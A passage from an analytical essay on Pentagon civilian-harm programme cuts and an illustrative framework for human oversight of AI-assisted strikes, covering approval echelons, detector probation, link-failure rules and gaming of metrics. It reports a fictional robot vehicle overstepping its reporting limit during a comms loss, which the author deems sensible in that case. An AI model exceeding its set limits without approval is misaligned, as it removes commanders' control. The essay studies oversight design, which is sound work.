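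The committee last met that month. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army each proposed abolishing the Center or cutting it heavily. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision, but much of the programme had already stopped. Staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army ended funding for the data platform. One command official did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

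The platform was supposed to support three of the Center's nine legal purposes. The review describes it as on track for first use in October 2025, but the appendix reports that users who tested it found it unusable. It might therefore not have been ready on time even with continued funding.

Two smaller findings matter for AI-assisted strikes. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. It also had not defined how certain an officer with engagement authority must be about a target's identity. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had asked only for common terminology. Even if that is right, investigators have no common standard for judging an officer who accepted a score of 0.9.

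The reviewers worked between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war with Iran. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called their report a "whitewash" that played down the cuts, according to The Intercept (2026). He lost his job in those cuts, so he has both direct knowledge of them and a grievance.

Later figures broadly support this account. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Center's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the cuts shrank the whole programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation arising from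 the use of 13,629 munitions. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, although Israeli strikes account for some of the reported harm.

The Center also helped build an AI assistant that analyses data on civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut assessment time by 97%. The Intercept gives no figure for its accuracy. Checking that accuracy would require good records of past harm, which the data platform was meant to collect.

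### The Pentagon's response

The DoD OIG recommended a plan to ensure that the Pentagon complied with the two laws on civilian harm. In a December 2025 memo, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partly agreed but rejected the need for a plan. He argued that the department complied because it had appointed the senior official that one law requires and still ran the Center with full-time staff. He promised to review the Center by the end of January 2026 and wider policy by the end of the year.

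The Inspector General answered that the first law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and that the second gives the Center specific tasks. The Inspector General's reading is better, since an office can have full-time staff and still be unable to do its work. That recommendation and a second one, on sharing lessons and training materials with the commands, remained unresolved in May. The review concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. Representative Adam Smith went further and told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

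Senior commanders had opposed the cuts. ProPublica reports that Hegseth polled them in early 2025 on three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small central office, or abolishing the programme. Nine commands chose the 65% cut, the smallest of the three, and two rejected all the options. In April 2026 Colby proposed moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff and restoring the programme to 70 full-time staff. That is about 35% of its former size, roughly the level the nine commands had chosen a year earlier.

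Hegseth had not approved the proposal by 31 August (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). The following month, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Colby's memo covers investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, according to ProPublica, which does not mention any plan to revive the data platform. Without some shared record, the 70 staff could investigate a strike thoroughly and still not know that another command had made the same mistake a month earlier.

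## A worked decision process for a whole force

The process below and its figures are illustrative, and no armed force uses this process. It starts from the limits used earlier, under which a brigade may approve strikes with no expected civilian deaths, a division those with up to five, and the theatre commander anything higher. It then adds the evidence, legal advice and time that each decision needs. Scherrenburg argues in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* that the threshold for handing a decision to a machine depends on the decision's impact. The same principle can determine how much checking people do.

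| Target and expected civilian deaths | Who approves | Evidence | Legal review | Minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that is firing, 0 | Brigade | Live video and an independent source less than 5 minutes old | Checklist agreed in advance, with the adviser on call | 2 minutes |
| Weapon or military vehicle that is not firing, 0 | Brigade | Two independent sources, both less than 15 minutes old | Adviser sees the file | 10 minutes |
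| Weapon or military vehicle, 1 to 5 | Division | Live video and an independent source less than 15 minutes old | Adviser sees the video | 10 minutes, or 4 if it is firing |
| Military building, 0 to 5 | Division | Two independent sources from the past 30 days and an image from the past 24 hours | Written advice | 1 hour |
| Person whom software has marked as a fighter, 0 to 5 | Division | Two independent sources from the past 7 days, only one of them phone data, and live video | Written advice | 1 hour |
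| Any of these, more than 5 | Theatre | The same, plus a second casualty estimate from a separate team | Written advice from the theatre's adviser | 2 hours, or 10 minutes for a weapon that is firing |
| Dual-use site, any number | Theatre | As for a military building, plus a study of what civilians would lose | Written advice from the theatre's adviser | 4 hours |

The table has no row for places on a no-strike list, because the theatre commander has to take a place off the list before anyone can propose striking it. Staff use the upper end of the plausible range of deaths, and if a target fits two rows, they follow the stricter one. The review time starts when the approving officer opens the original evidence.

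Anyone from the analyst to the crew can stop a strike, but only the approving post can restart it. Silence counts as refusal. The table does not cover unit self-defence or the interception of incoming missiles. The next day, a separate team examines every strike labelled as self-defence.

### A launcher firing from open ground

At 14:00 a rocket launcher in a field fires at a supply depot 30 kilometres away. A radar traces the rockets back to the field, and a drone points its camera at it. The detector labels the vehicle a rocket launcher with a score of 0.9. In the earlier example only about half of such flags marked real targets, so the label doesn't count as one of the two sources. The analyst looks for launch tubes and smoke in the video. The radar is a good second source because a wooden copy of a launcher can't fire rockets.

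The software searches 500 metres around the launcher, the distance set in the division's order, and finds no protected site. The video shows nobody nearby, so the estimate is zero. At 14:03 the brigade's duty officer opens the video while the legal adviser goes through the checklist over the radio. The officer can approve the strike at 14:05. Before firing, the artillery unit confirms with the drone crew that the launcher has not moved.

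If the launcher drives off at 14:04, it is no longer firing, and the review rises to ten minutes. Many launchers could escape this way, because crews often leave as soon as they have fired. The order could treat a launcher as still firing for ten minutes after its last rocket, as long as the drone has kept it in sight throughout and it stays in open ground.

### A building nominated from a database

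The software proposes a target on the edge of a town, a two-storey building that the database lists as a barracks. It estimates that a strike would kill four civilians in the flats next door, so the decision belongs to the division.

An analyst traces the entry to its original report and finds out when someone last observed soldiers there. Radio intercepts from the past week provide a second source. A drone takes a new image, and the analyst compares the building's outline with every ally's no-strike list and a stored copy of a public map. The legal adviser then writes an opinion, and the commander spends at least an hour on the file. The whole process might take half a day. The building will still be there, so the delay matters little unless the soldiers are about to leave.

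These steps protect nobody if staff can skip them. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report on the Minab school strike. Three unnamed people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for information that needed rechecking, and that commanders disregarded them. Much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, leaving fixed sites such as the school largely unverified.

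It makes sense to update mobile targets first, since a launcher's position goes out of date within minutes, but it is a mistake to leave unchecked buildings on the list of approved targets. In the illustration, the software therefore locks a target with an overdue file instead of issuing a warning. It will not send the target to a firing unit, and no commander can waive the age limit unless someone is attacking from the building.

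### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Who decides on the launcher | Who decides on the building | If no one answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate doubles | Brigade, because twice zero is zero | Theatre, because four becomes eight | No strike |
| The file proves three years old | Brigade, using live video | Nobody, until an analyst has verified the building again | The building leaves the target list after seven days |
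| The link to headquarters fails | Brigade, for up to six hours | Nobody, and any earlier approval lapses | The brigade keeps only the authority it already had |
| The legal adviser objects | Division | Theatre | No strike |
| An ally supplied the target | Brigade, once its own drone sees the launcher | Division, once its staff have seen the ally's evidence | No strike on the ally's word alone |

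Two farm workers walking into the field would affect the launcher decision more than any doubling, because the estimate would rise from zero to two and the decision would go to the division. If the launcher is still firing and the division doesn't answer, the delay could kill people at the depot. The division therefore needs a named deputy who takes the call after 60 seconds, and after another 60 seconds the call goes to the theatre's duty officer. If nobody answers, the brigade holds fire, keeps the launcher in view and warns the depot to take cover.

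The age of a file can matter for the launcher too, because a three-year-old map might omit a clinic that has since opened beside the field. This is one reason the brigade also needs live video.

When the legal adviser objects, the decision and the written objection go up one echelon. The higher commander can overrule the objection, so the adviser can delay a strike but not forbid it. If the objection is only that staff searched 100 metres instead of 500, they can repeat the search to 500 metres without referring the decision. A commander might try to avoid objections by choosing a compliant adviser, so a senior lawyer outside the unit should appoint the adviser and write their performance reports.

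Staff count the ally's radar and the brigade's own drone as two sources for the launcher. They count the ally's file and the database entry for the building as one source until the ally confirms that they are separate. The striking country's national representative can still refuse a strike.

### When the link fails

Two published proposals prescribe opposite responses to a lost communications link. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour partway through.

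*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that if a military AI system misses a scheduled check-in, it should be limited to reversible actions until contact returns.

Exceeding the limit was sensible in the story, because waiting could have killed the patient and the detour took only a few minutes. But a commander who approves a strike afterwards cannot undo it, so Sahoo's rule is better for strikes by a machine acting alone. A brigade has people who can judge the target, so it can keep the authority it held before the link failed, but it should not gain more.

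The rule also has to account for incentives. If a brigade lost all its authority when the link failed, the enemy could stop its strikes by jamming the radio. If it gained authority, its officers would have a reason to stay out of contact. The six-hour limit is a compromise because the brigade's knowledge of where friendly troops and civilians are gets worse the longer it is cut off.

### How a tool earns trust

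*HAIF* (2026), a framework for civilian teams that work with AI, bases a tool's autonomy on how well defined the task is, how easily people can check the result, how serious the consequences of a mistake would be and how well the tool has already done that task. A tool that has never done a task starts as unproven, whatever its general abilities, and can gain more autonomy only by doing the task well at lower levels. If a mistake would have very serious consequences, even a mature tool is limited to the second of four levels.

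A force could apply the same rule to the detector. While on probation, it may only show an analyst where to look. After promotion, its flag can count as one of the two required sources, if the other comes from a different sensor. The force decides on promotion separately for each terrain and task, so the detector might be promoted for finding launchers in open country but stay on probation in towns. Finding civilians needs its own test, because a model that recognises launchers well may still miss people under trees.

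Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem of terrain with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different.

The test also needs enough cases. If 18 of 20 sampled flags prove right, the observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If 190 of 200 prove right, the plausible range is about 91% to 97%. In this illustration, promotion therefore requires 190 correct flags out of 200. Each new software version returns to probation, which developers can shorten by first running the new version on stored images from the same area.

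The people using the tool have to pass a test as well. In a four-hour exercise, a brigade's officers receive 200 recommendations, including 20 false targets planted by the organisers. To keep its authority, the brigade must stop at least 18 of the 20. It must also approve at least 150 of the 180 real targets, because otherwise officers could pass by rejecting everything. The organisers should cut the radio link for part of the exercise. They should never plant false targets in a live system, because one might reach an artillery unit.

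### How a force withdraws trust

During operations, the force tracks how often reviewers override the tool and how often the targets they approve prove wrong. The two rates are more useful together:

| | Few approved targets prove wrong | Many approved targets prove wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject few recommendations | The tool and its reviewers are doing well | Reviewers are accepting errors, so authority moves up an echelon |
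| Reviewers reject many recommendations | The tool returns to probation while staff check a sample of the rejected targets | The force suspends the tool |

The sample of rejected targets shows whether reviewers are catching the tool's mistakes or distrusting a good tool.

In the illustration, the brigade loses its authority if more than five of the last 100 approved targets that investigators checked were wrong. Its decisions pass to the division the same day. This happens automatically because a commander in the middle of a battle will always have a reason to postpone it. The theatre commander must approve a new set of results before the brigade regains its authority.

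Investigations of strikes can take weeks, so the force also needs an earlier warning. A separate team could check 20 of each day's flags against new images, which would give 280 results in two weeks. Sahoo suggests reducing a system's freedom in steps as a score of human control falls. The score equals the lowest of six measures, so a high result on one cannot offset a low result on another. Sahoo demonstrates the idea with an invented surveillance mission, so no field evidence supports the thresholds.

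Moving authority up to the division adds to the division's work. With only the three reviewers from the earlier example, it can handle fewer than 18 recommendations an hour, but it will receive 24 if two brigades that each send 12 an hour lose their authority. The division has to limit how many it accepts, or its reviewers will rush and the change will not have made anything safer.

The enemy could also exploit the rule by setting out decoys until a brigade's error rate crosses the limit. The force can reduce the damage by withdrawing authority only for the affected district and type of target. The brigade could then still strike a launcher in the next valley.

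### What three published designs add

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want to stop an AI supplier from controlling what an armed force can do. They argue that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough, and that the system itself should have four properties:

- **Contestability:** authorised staff can reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work.
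- **Traceability:** staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output.
- **Escalation:** ambiguous or dangerous cases go to a higher level automatically.
- **No self-execution:** an output cannot trigger an attack by itself.

The illustration has versions of all four, but much of it relies on officers following orders. Wei and Shu add that software should enforce the rules, as the lock on old files does. They also ask what happens if a supplier withdraws its model or the force has not certified it for the task. A system that stops working is safer than one that carries on unchecked, but the force also needs a replacement, so a brigade could rehearse with a second model or without any model.

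One recommendation is that allies use shared formats to record data sources, restrictions and approvals. They could then use different models and still follow each other's decisions.

The paper's argument is conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep the detailed methods behind their design secret, so outsiders cannot test them. Read strictly, the ban on self-execution would rule out automatic missile defence, so that would need an exemption. An officer who approves each strike after five seconds could also satisfy all four properties. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, includes a similar approval step and requires the system to trace its reasons to the data it consulted. A reviewer could check those reasons against the data, but only the minimum times in the table ensure time to do so.

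Probasco and colleagues propose a responsible-AI officer in each unit, similar to the safety officers that units already have. This officer would advise users, pass on new research and report AI errors to higher headquarters. Collecting these reports centrally would let brigades learn from each other's mistakes, and publishing some could help other armed forces and civilians. Operators involved in lethal decisions could also be required to pass an exam before using the tools.

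In the illustration, the responsible-AI officer would keep the record of error and override rates, but might work for the commander whose authority is at stake. Sending the figures to the division and the theatre at the same time would make them harder to suppress.

Hepworth and colleagues add a way to handle cases that no table covers. They build on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how. A machine would receive the commander's purpose, its limits and the events it must report, then repeat the mission back before starting. They argue that constant human control is too slow for some battles and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack.

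A statement of purpose would help a brigade too. If the order says the aim is to protect the depot, and the crew have abandoned the launcher with no rockets left, an officer can see that the strike is no longer urgent. For strikes, though, officers should use the purpose only to show more restraint than the table requires, not to exceed its limits, because almost any strike might seem to serve the purpose.

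### Delay, gaming and complexity

The argument against delay is that enemies scatter once a war begins, so an hour spent on each building could let many soldiers and weapons escape. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two of CNN's sources as saying that commanders went ahead with outdated files for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

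For buildings, a force can do most of the work before the war. TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, who said that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of possible targets in Iran and that the lesson was to review such lists periodically and more closely. Checking 1,000 buildings every 30 days, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours, which is full-time work for three or four analysts. On the first day of a war, the force could strike the verified buildings and leave the others until someone has checked them.

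This reply does not work for the launcher, because a two-minute review could allow another salvo, which might kill people. The delay is justified only if it prevents enough mistakes, so the force should compare one-minute and two-minute reviews in exercises. If officers catch as many false targets in one minute as in two, the minimum should be one minute.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Staff might choose convenient inputs for the casualty estimate or describe a parked launcher as firing. A cluster of estimates just under the limit would be a warning sign. If a division records 40 strikes with an estimate of five and only three with an estimate of six, someone should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a switch to smaller bombs. A separate team could recalculate one estimate in 20, chosen at random, to check whether the staff's figures are consistently too low.

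Officers can also game the measures of trust. A reviewer who knows that headquarters watches the override rate might reject a few recommendations at random to seem careful. Tests that use planted false targets are harder to game because the officer has to reject those specific targets.

The table's complexity may be the most serious difficulty, because a tired officer under shellfire cannot apply seven rows and their exceptions from memory. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites earlier work suggesting that time pressure and operational complexity can make human oversight more formal than meaningful.

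A brigade officer needs only the first two rows, since all other cases go to a higher commander. The software can display the correct row, but if it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, it will display the wrong one. The officer should therefore check the video to confirm what the target is, whether it is firing and whether anyone is near it. If any of this is unclear, the decision goes to the division.

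The force can test whether the table is simple enough by giving duty officers 30 mixed cases near the end of a night shift. If the officers often choose the wrong commander, the force should merge rows until they stop making that mistake, even if some strikes then go to a higher commander than necessary.
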